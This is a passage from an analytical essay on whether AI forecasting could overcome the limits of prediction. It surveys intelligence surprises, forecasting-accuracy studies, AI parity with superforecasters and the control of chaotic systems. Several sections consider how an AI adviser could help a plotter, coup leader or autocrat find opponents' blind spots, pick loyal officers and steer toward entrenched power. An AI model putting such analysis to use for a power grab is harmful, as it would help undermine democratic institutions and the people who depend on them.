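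Gat underrates the objection that an attacker can wait until his victim is off guard. He replies that an unbroken run of successes is still astonishing. But suppose a garrison is alert on four days out of five and the attacker can tell which days. If he attacks only when it isn't alert, he achieves surprise every time, even though the garrison is usually ready. The list also leaves out any attack that the planner called off because the victim had noticed. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings tend to go unnoticed, because nobody pays attention to a disaster that didn't happen.

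Ariel Levite's definition of "surprise" in INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, a reply to Gat, covers failure to prepare as well as failure to predict. An attack can therefore surprise a government whose own analysts predicted it.

### Signals and noise

In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the locations of American warships within Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers read the message about two months before Japan attacked. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why clues like this one did not prevent the surprise. She called clues to the enemy's actual plans "signals" and irrelevant or misleading clues "noise". Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and plenty of evidence pointed to attacks elsewhere, so the Honolulu message stands out mainly to readers who already know what happened on 7 December.

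Collecting more information doesn't always help. Suppose an army masses on the border before every attack, but also holds nine exercises there for every attack. A defender who sees the troops should put the chance of an attack at only 10%, and a sharper photograph of them wouldn't change that. The defender needs a clue that distinguishes an attack from an exercise, such as fresh blood supplies in the field hospitals. A machine that read everything would find more of these clues, but it would also find more noise, some of it planted by the enemy.

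Gat recounts how Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence when Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, later explained the difficulty with a story about two parrots. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue one predicts peace. After thousands of days on which the blue parrot has been right, which would you believe? The blue parrot would have a very good Brier score, even though its predictions don't distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

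In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed most of the major ones more on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, than on analysts who miss the relevant facts. He also thought that most proposed remedies were impractical or created new problems. For instance, a government that always assumes the worst has to keep its reserves mobilised, which is expensive and teaches everyone to ignore alarms. It may also frighten the enemy into attacking. Appointing a devil's advocate is cheaper, but people soon learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree.

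Betts concludes that some warnings will always fail, but this doesn't mean that any particular attack was unpredictable. If leaders often dismiss correct estimates, then someone must often have made a correct one.

### Handel's paradox

Handel, an Israeli-born scholar of strategy, was also pessimistic about preventing surprise attacks, and summed up the difficulties in several paradoxes. The best known is that "the greater the risk, the smaller it becomes". Defenders think an attacker is unlikely to try a very risky plan, so they don't prepare for it, which makes the plan less risky.

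Imagine an attacker choosing between two plans. The defenders think the cautious one is much more likely, and prepare accordingly:

| Plan | Chance that defenders prepare for it | Success if they prepare | Success if they don't | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 30% | 85% | 47% |
| Daring | 10% | 10% | 80% | 73% |

The daring plan is worse against both prepared and unprepared defenders, but it is the better choice because the defenders will probably be unprepared for it. Defenders who understood this would shift some of their preparation to the daring plan. If each percentage point of preparation taken from one plan adds a point to the other, their best split is about 49% and 31%, which leaves the attacker with a 58% chance of success whichever plan he chooses. Their disbelief therefore gave him an extra 15 percentage points. Thinking harder can't lower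 his chance below 58%, because the defenders don't have enough troops to prepare fully for both plans.

### Attacks that left evidence

In the autumn of 1973, Egypt and Syria massed their armies on Israel's borders in plain view. Israeli military intelligence took the Egyptian build-up for a routine exercise. It thought the Syrians were massing because they feared an Israeli attack, after Israel shot down 12 of their aircraft on 13 September. Both explanations were reasonable but wrong. A confidant of the Egyptian president warned Israel the night before the war, which was late but still useful.

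Although their analysts expected no war, Israel's generals had already sent another armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. They were responding to what the Syrian army could do, without knowing what it intended. Gat thinks this brigade, together with a reserve brigade that Israel had moved closer earlier in the year, saved the heights.

The evidence before Hamas's attack of October 2023 was more specific. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz reviews it in *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*, published in Military Strategy Magazine. Israeli intelligence reportedly obtained Hamas's invasion plan at least a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for at least part of the plan, and soldiers watching the border repeatedly reported rehearsals for breaching the fence. Officials mostly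 accepted that the plan and the training were real but thought Hamas could not carry out the plan. Days before the attack, they believed Hamas could break through the fence in a few places at most, but it broke through in about 30.

Wirtz argues that the officials had judged the balance of forces correctly. Hamas could not have fought its way past an alert Israeli army, but the army wasn't alert. The officials' disbelief thus helped the plan succeed, as Handel's paradox implies.

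Technology contributed to the failure. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) describes leaders who trusted advanced warning systems so much that they overlooked simple ways around them. Hamas sent its real orders by courier or secure landline and used lines it knew Israel was tapping to talk about not wanting to fight. A machine reading all of Israel's intercepts would have taken in this misleading talk too. But it could also have compared the captured plan with the exercises, so the uncertainty about what Hamas could do looks largely reducible. The date was harder to predict, especially since, according to Gat, Israel's security services had no informer among the thousands of fighters who spent the night preparing.

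### Governments that collapsed

A government's weakness can be much harder to see than an army on a border. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. The Shah fled five months later. American officials had few contacts among his religious opponents and didn't know he had cancer. They also assumed he would use his full strength if he were in real danger, so his restraint reassured them.

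Better spying would have uncovered the cancer. It might not have shown how long the army would hold together, because people who fear a regime hide their opinions, and each soldier's willingness to fire on a crowd depended partly on what the others did.

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell even faster. Rebels launched an offensive on 27 November 2024, after more than four years in which the front lines had hardly moved, and entered Damascus on 8 December. Observers already knew that Assad's soldiers were badly paid and that his foreign allies had troubles of their own, but a weak army can survive for years if nobody tests it. Even the rebels seem to have begun with more limited aims than overthrowing him. Nobody knew how few units would fight once Aleppo had fallen, perhaps not even the soldiers themselves.

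These two collapses support the first premise better than the surprise attacks do. Somebody has to plan a surprise attack, so information about it exists beforehand, even if it is well guarded. A government's collapse may depend on choices that thousands of people haven't made yet.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 involved both kinds of uncertainty. American intelligence announced that the invasion was coming and gave a date that was two days early. Gat suspects that it had a source in the Russian leadership. Ukraine's government thought that Vladimir Putin was bluffing, as did almost every Israeli expert Gat heard. But American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it held. Spies could learn what a few men in Moscow had decided, but they could not steal a record of how hard the Ukrainians would fight, because none existed. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*,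 challenges the habit of sorting warnings simply into successes and failures, and the American warning was clearly partly a success and partly a failure.

### How accurate analysts usually are

Famous failures are a biased sample of intelligence work. A fairer test scores every forecast a group of analysts makes, but most intelligence organisations don't keep such a record, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). A Canadian government unit is an exception.

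Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that intelligence analysts made between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074, about 70% lower than the 0.240 they would have scored by always forecasting the base rate.

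They were also too cautious. When they gave an event a 75% chance, about 90% would have been more accurate. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple rule for making every forecast more extreme would have lowered the score to about 0.06. They derived the rule from the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones, but the improvement suggests that even good analysts left some uncertainty that could have been reduced. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found good accuracy and excessive caution in a larger set of forecasts.

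These results are much better than those of Tetlock's experts, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the two are comparable. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% looked less than a year ahead. More than half scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers report that the best teams of volunteers in the IARPA tournament, who had no secret information, had similar scores over similar periods.

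Tetlock and Mellers also object that an average treats every mistake alike. Analysts whose only mistake was about a third world war would still have an excellent average. The Canadian record includes 2011, when uprisings spread across the Arab world, but the average doesn't show how well the analysts foresaw them. So the study shows that ordinary political events are often quite predictable a few months ahead, at least for specialists, but it can't show that rare, important ones are.

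Analysts did worse on another set of questions. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared the forecasts in American intelligence reports with those of a prediction market, where analysts bet on events over a classified network. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate, and Stastny and Lehner thought the wisdom of crowds might explain why.

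Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed their data. The market's average Brier score was 0.188, and the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports scored 0.252. But the readers' own forecasts scored 0.194 before they read the reports, about the same as the market's, and improved to 0.150 afterwards. The reports were evidently useful, and readers probably added errors of their own when they guessed what probability an author had in mind. The study therefore doesn't show whether the market was more accurate than the reports.

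Some questions remain hard even for people with security clearances. The market's Brier score of 0.188 was only moderately better than the 0.25 of a fifty-fifty guess, and if a quarter of the events happened, a forecaster who knew only that rate would have done as well. The readers' scores ranged widely, from 0.145 for the best to 0.362 for the worst, so some readers did much worse than any limit on prediction would explain.

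### Brenner's case against an AI oracle

Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but argues that it will not eliminate strategic surprise. In his later essay, he gives three main reasons: the data are often missing or false, the people in charge have closed minds, and the future is not determined. Of these, only the undetermined future is a source of irreducible uncertainty.

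Brenner's example of missing data is the Cuban missile crisis. The United States stopped flying spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in 1962 because officials disagreed about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a machine trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake. It might, but it could also have calculated that another flight was worth the risk, and the next flights found the missiles.

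Some of the obstacles Brenner describes are smaller for a ruler watching his own country. An autocrat can abolish the legal limits on data and the secrecy rules that keep agencies from sharing it. But false information may be a worse problem for an autocrat than for a democratic government, because his officials are afraid to give him bad news.

As an example of closed minds, Brenner cites the American officers who refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. Harlan Ullman, an American strategist, similarly doubts that an AI prediction of disaster would have overcome groupthink about disbanding the Iraqi army in 2003. These are good reasons to expect leaders to keep ignoring warnings, but they aren't evidence that the warnings would be wrong, and they matter much less for a ruler who trusts his machine. The risk for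 that ruler is different, because Brenner expects a humanlike machine to have its own biases and argue for them persuasively. If rival systems did reach a consensus, he thinks surprise would become more likely.

Brenner's third reason would limit even a perfect analyst with an attentive employer, but none of the attacks he discusses illustrates it. The Japanese and Egyptian leaders had made their decisions before the attacks on Pearl Harbor and across the Suez Canal, and the missiles were already in Cuba. Iran and Syria would have been better examples. His conclusion that surprise will continue is therefore probably right, but most of his evidence concerns uncertainty that somebody could have reduced.

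### Whom surprise favours

In a surprise attack, unpredictability handicaps the defender, because only the planner knows the date, whereas the ceiling argument treats it as a handicap for the planner. Wirtz argues that this advantage draws weak parties to surprise, because for a few hours they meet no organised resistance and can do things that would be impossible against an alert opponent.

The advantage of surprise is usually brief. Once the victim recovers, the stronger side can use its strength, as Israel did in Gaza. A coup may be over before the victim recovers. If the president is under arrest by dawn and most officers want to be on the winning side, the stronger side may never assemble. If the first night goes well, surprise could be worth more to a plotter than to an invading army.

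A takeover from within office takes too long to work like a surprise attack, but the leader can still benefit from disbelief. People in an old democracy may think a president so unlikely to ignore the courts that they don't plan for it. Each step also has an innocent explanation, just as an army may be massing for an exercise or to impress its own public.

An adviser could help either kind of plotter by working out what his opponents refuse to believe. This requires a good understanding of how particular people interpret evidence now, which their past statements, war games and contingency plans may reveal. It doesn't require a forecast of the distant future. Defenders with a comparable machine could use it to find their own blind spots, which would help if they were willing to act on the findings.

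## Whether AI forecasters can go far beyond the best humans

The second premise of the ceiling argument is that the best human forecasters are already near the limit. If so, AI systems should barely improve after catching up with them, whereas if people are far from the limit, AI systems should keep improving well past them. Until recently nobody could test this, because AI systems were plainly worse than the best people. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still ranked superforecasters above every model. By the end of 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with the best people.

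### How AI systems caught up

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. A program generates half of the questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices and counts of political violence. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

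The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several language models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, since a test can miss a real difference. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

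The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. It concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained in *Not So Fast* that the people in the comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

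A more serious difficulty is that ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price with each market question. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were reliably less accurate. None was reliably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the lucky results that 527 tests will produce. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants saw a slightly less accurate price from ten days earlier. But three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying the older price would have.

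Dominus also looked at AI models that the institute had run twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. On a scale where 50 is a coin-flip and 100 is perfect, they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the people betting in the markets. The best entries are more sophisticated, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they rely on prices. According to Good Judgment, an AI system that the Financial Times tested on American interest-rate decisions matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market data.

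An AI system that starts from a good market price and improves it slightly could match superforecasters, yet be much less accurate than they are when no price is available. An autocrat's adviser would face that problem, because no market will quote a price on whether a particular brigade is about to mutiny. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so their comparison with the AI systems was fair in that respect.

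### Contests against live opponents

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tests AI systems against people who are still competing. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things like the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres.

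Luck has a large effect on any one contest. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that the same system was around fortieth partway through the summer Cup. Each Cup also covers only about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world.

Metaculus's other contest is a better test of the second premise. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, form one team, and the ten best AI systems form the other. The professionals can read and discuss one another's forecasts, which meets Good Judgment's objection about teamwork, and the machines can't see them. If the machines' team gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave it h, the score is

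100 × ln(b/h)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for each season. The last column below converts it into the probability the machines would have given to a correct answer that the professionals put at 50%.

| Season | Score | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
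| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every AI forecaster.

### How parity bears on headroom

Both sides of the dispute about the second premise can accept that AI forecasters would reach the human level, so reaching it supports neither side. Their score hardly changed between the spring and summer of 2026, which is consistent with a ceiling but doesn't rule out steady improvement. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects about two more years of results to settle the matter.

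Even a long plateau in the accuracy of AI forecasters would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from what people have written, and many of them also use prices that people have set. They might stall near the human level because they had run out of human judgement to learn from, even though a lot of uncertainty could still be reduced.

Disagreement between equally good forecasters is better evidence. If one forecaster gives an event the probability a, another gives it b, and the outcome is y (1 or 0), then the squared error of their average is

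((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)²

The last term is never positive, so the averaged forecast is at least as accurate as the two forecasters are on average, and more accurate whenever they disagree. Suppose a team of people and a team of machines both have a Brier score of 0.15, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would give a score of 0.14. Neither team could then have been at the limit, because averaging forecasts that were already available would have beaten both. Metaculus's two teams answer the same questions, so its records could be used to calculate a minimum for the room for improvement.

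Another reason to expect some room for improvement is that AI forecasters still make elementary mistakes. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future (2026) that they can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply the rules of probability, and are sometimes overconfident. A year earlier, the writer thought the best language models were no match for the best people, but now doubts that the models are close to their ceiling. Someone who works with such a company might be expected to think so. Still, a system that matches professionals despite these faults should beat them once the faults are fixed, by an amount that depends on how much the faults reduced its accuracy.

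### Returns to forecasting effort

Spending more on forecasting doesn't reliably help. Jeffrey Liang, who won the September Cup, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. It beat those of four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Adding more machines can also hurt. When Wilson combined all 274 instead of the best ten, their score against the professionals fell from −0.26 to −12.08.

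Better general-purpose models have probably improved AI forecasting more than the additions developers build around them. Developers usually start with a model such as Claude or ChatGPT and add instructions, search tools and ways to combine several attempts. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that good additions improve forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in the models. If that is right, a developer who adds nothing will catch up with today's best systems within a year by waiting for new models. The estimate doesn't show whether models will keep improving at forecasting, which is the point in dispute.

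AI forecasters have made forecasts much cheaper, whether or not they make them more accurate. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, though all three could be wrong and nobody will know until 2040. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Even if an AI system were no more accurate than they are, a ruler could ask it about every judge, regiment and provincial governor each morning, which no government could afford to do with human forecasters.

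### The case for a plateau

The belief that AI forecasters will stop improving near the human level rests partly on older studies in which elaborate methods barely beat simple ones. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football games and films' box-office takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that the markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. The football model used only which team was at home and how many games each had won. Daniel Reeves thinks such models may already be near the limit of accuracy, with chaos causing most of the remaining error.

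Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, for example by capping team spending on players. The simple model for films also used the number of cinemas showing each film and how often people had searched for it online, which already separates a blockbuster from an obscure film. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the objection about sport and looked separately at games between winning teams and losing ones. The market's typical error in those games was still 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model.

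Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters do much better on world events than on sport. Metaculus's professionals improve on a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.13 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. This slightly overstates the difference, because about 70% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions turn out "no", so giving every question a 30% chance of "yes" would score about 0.21 instead of 0.25. The professionals improve on that score by about 0.09, still roughly twice the figure for sport.

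That shows that politics is more predictable than football, but not how far human forecasts fall short of the best possible accuracy. The small gap between the markets and the models doesn't show this either, because two methods that rely on much the same public facts can be similarly accurate and still be well short of that limit.

The Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020 by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, tested more methods on far more data. It gave 160 teams survey data on several thousand American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, were not very accurate and did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

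This is stronger evidence that analyzing the same data more cleverly may help little. Further evidence is that conflict models trained only on past violence matched or beat models with many more indicators. But several thousand families are a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables matter, and a survey can miss whatever changed a child's life. A machine with the family's messages, or a much better general understanding of people, would have an easier task. The challenge is therefore more relevant to an adviser who has to work from surveys and statistics than to one who works for the secret police and can read private messages.

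Astral Codex Ten quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as arguing in 2025 that people do many tasks about as well as the randomness of the world allows. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The AI systems that won the Cup beat individuals on a mixture of subjects, but only drew with a professional team. The draw also fits the opposite view, that AI systems are on their way to overtaking the best human forecasters. The prediction would be doubtful if AI teams beat professional ones by a clear margin on political questions for several seasons running. People could disagree about how large a margin would be "meaningful", and human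 forecasters who use AI for their research will make it harder to compare human and AI performance.

### Alexander's estimates of the limit

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. To guess how far, he uses a scale on which Metaculus's professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. Samotsvety, a small team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50.

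He estimates that the best possible AI would score 56 if it improved on the best people by as much as the markets in Goel and Reeves's study improved on simple models, and 65 if it improved on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters. His highest figure, 85, comes from chess, where the best programs can give a top human player an advantage of more than two pawns and still win. He rounds this up to three pawns, which he takes to be about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and assumes that the best forecasters are equally far below the best possible AI.

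Alexander then imagines a prediction market run by forecasters somewhere between the professionals and Samotsvety. The market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, the best possible AI would give the event 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the comparison.

These are rough guesses, as Alexander says himself. He relied on AI systems for some of the arithmetic and on Samotsvety's own account of its record. The chess comparison is especially sensitive to Samotsvety's score, because it sets the limit by adding three times the group's lead over the professionals to that score. A score of 40 would put the limit at 55, and a score of 50 would put it at 95. All three comparisons assume that the next advance in forecasting will be about as large as some earlier one, and none of them measures how predictable politics is.

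An improvement from 50% to 54% sounds trivial, but it is an average, and the gains on particular questions must be larger. Suppose that half of all events priced at 50% happen. If the AI gave 54% to every event that was going to happen and 46% to every event that wasn't, then its forecasts of 54% would always come true. It would be absurdly underconfident, and anyone who noticed could replace its forecasts with 100% and 0%. A well-calibrated AI's forecasts have to be more spread out. If their variance is V, the average forecast for the events that happen is

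0.5 + 2V

and the expected Brier score is 0.25 − V. An average of 54% means a variance of 0.02. The AI could achieve this by giving every event either 36% or 64%. Or it could say 50% for 92 events in every hundred and know for certain what would happen in the other eight.

| Average forecast for events that happen | Brier score | If the gain is even, it forecasts | If the gain is concentrated, it is certain about |
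|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the market) | 0.25 | 50% every time | 0 events in 100 |
| 54% | 0.23 | 36% or 64% | 8 in 100 |
| 56% | 0.22 | 33% or 67% | 12 in 100 |
| 62% | 0.19 | 26% or 74% | 24 in 100 |

A plotter with a hundred wavering officers to choose from would probably prefer an adviser whose gains in accuracy were concentrated on a few of them. If the adviser knew for certain what eight officers would do, the plotter could approach those of the eight who would be loyal to him and leave the other 92 alone. He couldn't tell from a Brier score whether his adviser's gains were concentrated in this way. The score also leaves out questions nobody thought to ask, and Alexander expects a much better forecaster to be better at noticing those too.

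### Forecasts that the contests leave out

All these contests reward accuracy on clearly worded questions that resolve within months. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Unprecedented events may be harder for both people and AI to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because they start from base rates. Base rates may also be a poor guide to a takeover in an old democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, may offer some relevant evidence. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI companies' systems with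 those of experts and Metaculus users.

Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a mutiny if a suspect brigade stays in the capital. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to a year later thought the machines were still behind the best people. Prediction markets offer few conditional bets, so trading profits there don't show how well a machine makes conditional forecasts. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show whether the condition would cause the outcome. A machine can be excellent at ordinary forecasts and still be unable to predict how the garrison would react if the president arrested a general.

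## Predicting events and steering them

The forecasters in these contests only watch events, but a strategist can act, see what happens and act again. The third premise of the ceiling argument is that strategic advantage depends on foreseeing outcomes beyond the prediction horizon. Its truth depends largely on whether the strategist has to fix the whole plan in advance.

Suppose a president wants a majority on a nine-member constitutional court within four years. He could make a fixed plan today, deciding which judges to push into retirement, whom to nominate, and which parties will confirm each nominee. That plan fails if one of those parties leaves his coalition in the second year. He could instead plan one step at a time, filling the first vacancy and choosing the second step after he sees how the parties and the other judges react. This is steering, or moving events toward a goal by repeated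 action and correction.

Suppose a planner's estimate of the situation starts with an error of 0.001, and the error doubles at every step. After eight steps it is 0.256. If the planner measures again after each step, with the same accuracy, and corrects the plan, the error only reaches about 0.002 before each correction, however long the plan lasts. The horizon formula still applies, but it limits the time between corrections instead of the length of the plan.

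Correcting a mistake helps only before it becomes irreversible. A president can withdraw an unpopular nominee and try another, but officers who have surrounded the palace can't call off the coup and try again the next week. The officers have to get more right in advance, although they mostly need to predict only the next few hours.

### Controlling a chaotic system

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that a controller can steer a chaotic system without being able to predict it far ahead. Such a system keeps passing close to regular cycles but never settles into one, because every cycle is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The controller studies records of the system's past motion, picks a useful cycle, and works out how small errors grow or shrink near it. The controller waits until the system happens to come near that cycle, then measures it on each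 pass and slightly adjusts a setting so that the next pass lands where the remaining error will shrink by itself.

The logistic map, which turns a number x into αx(1 − x), gives a simple example. With α set to 3.9, the map is chaotic, but a value of x near 0.744 stays unchanged. If x starts 0.005 above that value, it will be about 0.010 below it after one step and 0.018 above it after two, and it soon moves far away. Raising α to 3.95 for only the first step brings x to within 0.0002 of the unchanged value. The remaining error will grow again, so the controller has to keep monitoring x, but later adjustments can be tiny.

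The controller needs only a local model, one that is accurate near the chosen cycle, and not the system's equations. But weaker controllers have to wait longer. In Ott and colleagues' numerical example, their formula implies that reducing the largest permitted adjustment to a tenth of its size makes the average wait about fifteen times as long. Random disturbances can also knock the system away from the cycle, so that the controller has to wait for it to return, and the method doesn't work if this happens often.

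Later work on targeting shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity. If errors double at every step, so do the effects of deliberate pushes, and a push of 0.001 can move the system by 0.256 eight steps later. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes how to choose a small push that sends the system quickly to a desired state. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first demonstration in a physical experiment. In *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), the system in one case reached its target in about 10 units of time, instead of the usual 10 billion or so.

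So the sensitivity that ruins long forecasts can also give small actions large effects. Ott and colleagues point out that in a system without chaos, small adjustments produce only small changes. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* attributes a similar idea, from about 1950, to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control."

Targeting still requires foresight, though. To aim a push eight steps ahead, the controller has to know the present state well enough to predict that far, or correct the course along the way.

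### Whether politicians can steer like this

Controlling a chaotic system requires frequent measurements, a good local model and the power to act. Politicians differ widely in how much of each they have.

Measurements have to be fast compared with events. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with systems that change as fast as an experimenter can measure and respond to them. They calculated each correction one or more cycles ahead, so slow information brings back some of the need to forecast. In the doubling example, a planner who acts on information three steps old has an error of 0.008 instead of 0.002. A ruler with good surveillance can check on his generals every day, though frightened people may mislead him. A plotter can sound out only a few officers, and any of them might report him.

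A good local model is harder to get. Flake, Sun and Lee (1993), in *Exploiting Chaos to Control the Future*, note that the original method requires considerable knowledge of the system and assumes that effects are proportional to their causes. They trained neural networks to learn the system and control it instead. Proportional effects may be a reasonable approximation when a president trades small favours for votes, but they are a bad one near a threshold, where arresting one more journalist might provoke no protest or a mass protest. Physicists also learn their local models by watching a system return many times to nearly the same state, which countries seldom do. Individual politicians repeat themselves more, and an adviser can learn a lot from the record of a legislator who votes two hundred times a year.

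An incumbent controls appointments, budgets and the police, so he can do far more than a plotter. But unlike the experimenter, who is the only person adjusting the system, a president has opponents who push back and adapt.

Whether small pushes can steer a system also depends on the goal. Ott and colleagues stabilise a cycle that the system already passes near, and targeting works only for states that the system can reach. A ruler who stays in office by playing quarrelling factions against one another does something similar. It is much less clear that small pushes could turn an old democracy into a dictatorship. Steering is therefore most useful to a leader who already has substantial power, and the third premise looks weak in his case.

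### An AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman defend the third premise by imagining two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. The human's advisers can simulate the effects of a decision, but they have to justify it by a result she can check, such as gaining market share by selling a product at a loss. The AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that pays off only if the company sticks to it. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would trust such a strategy blindly, and conclude that the AI chief executive would have a small advantage over the human, if any.

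They also doubt that a machine could easily learn such strategies by trial and error. If it finds out only at the end whether a long series of actions worked, and any action might ruin everything, it rarely has a success to learn from. If each action has a 10% chance of causing ruin, only about one attempt in 200 survives fifty actions. The game-playing program AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a real company.

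These are good arguments against elaborate fixed plans, but a chief executive can have a distant goal and still choose each step by its visible results. The contest does not include an AI that works this way. This approach would also suit an autocrat, who could check how many judges or votes each step had gained him and stop following advice that failed. Barak and Edelman themselves find it plausible that AI advisers could help set high-level strategy.

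On the forum LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy replied to Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. Chaos wipes out the influence of the starting state in systems that stay within bounds, but wealth and technology have long kept growing without reaching a limit. An early lead in them might therefore last, even if nobody could predict the details. This reply works better for companies than for politics, because a party's share of the seats in parliament can't exceed 100%, although a leader's money and his hold over the police can grow for years.

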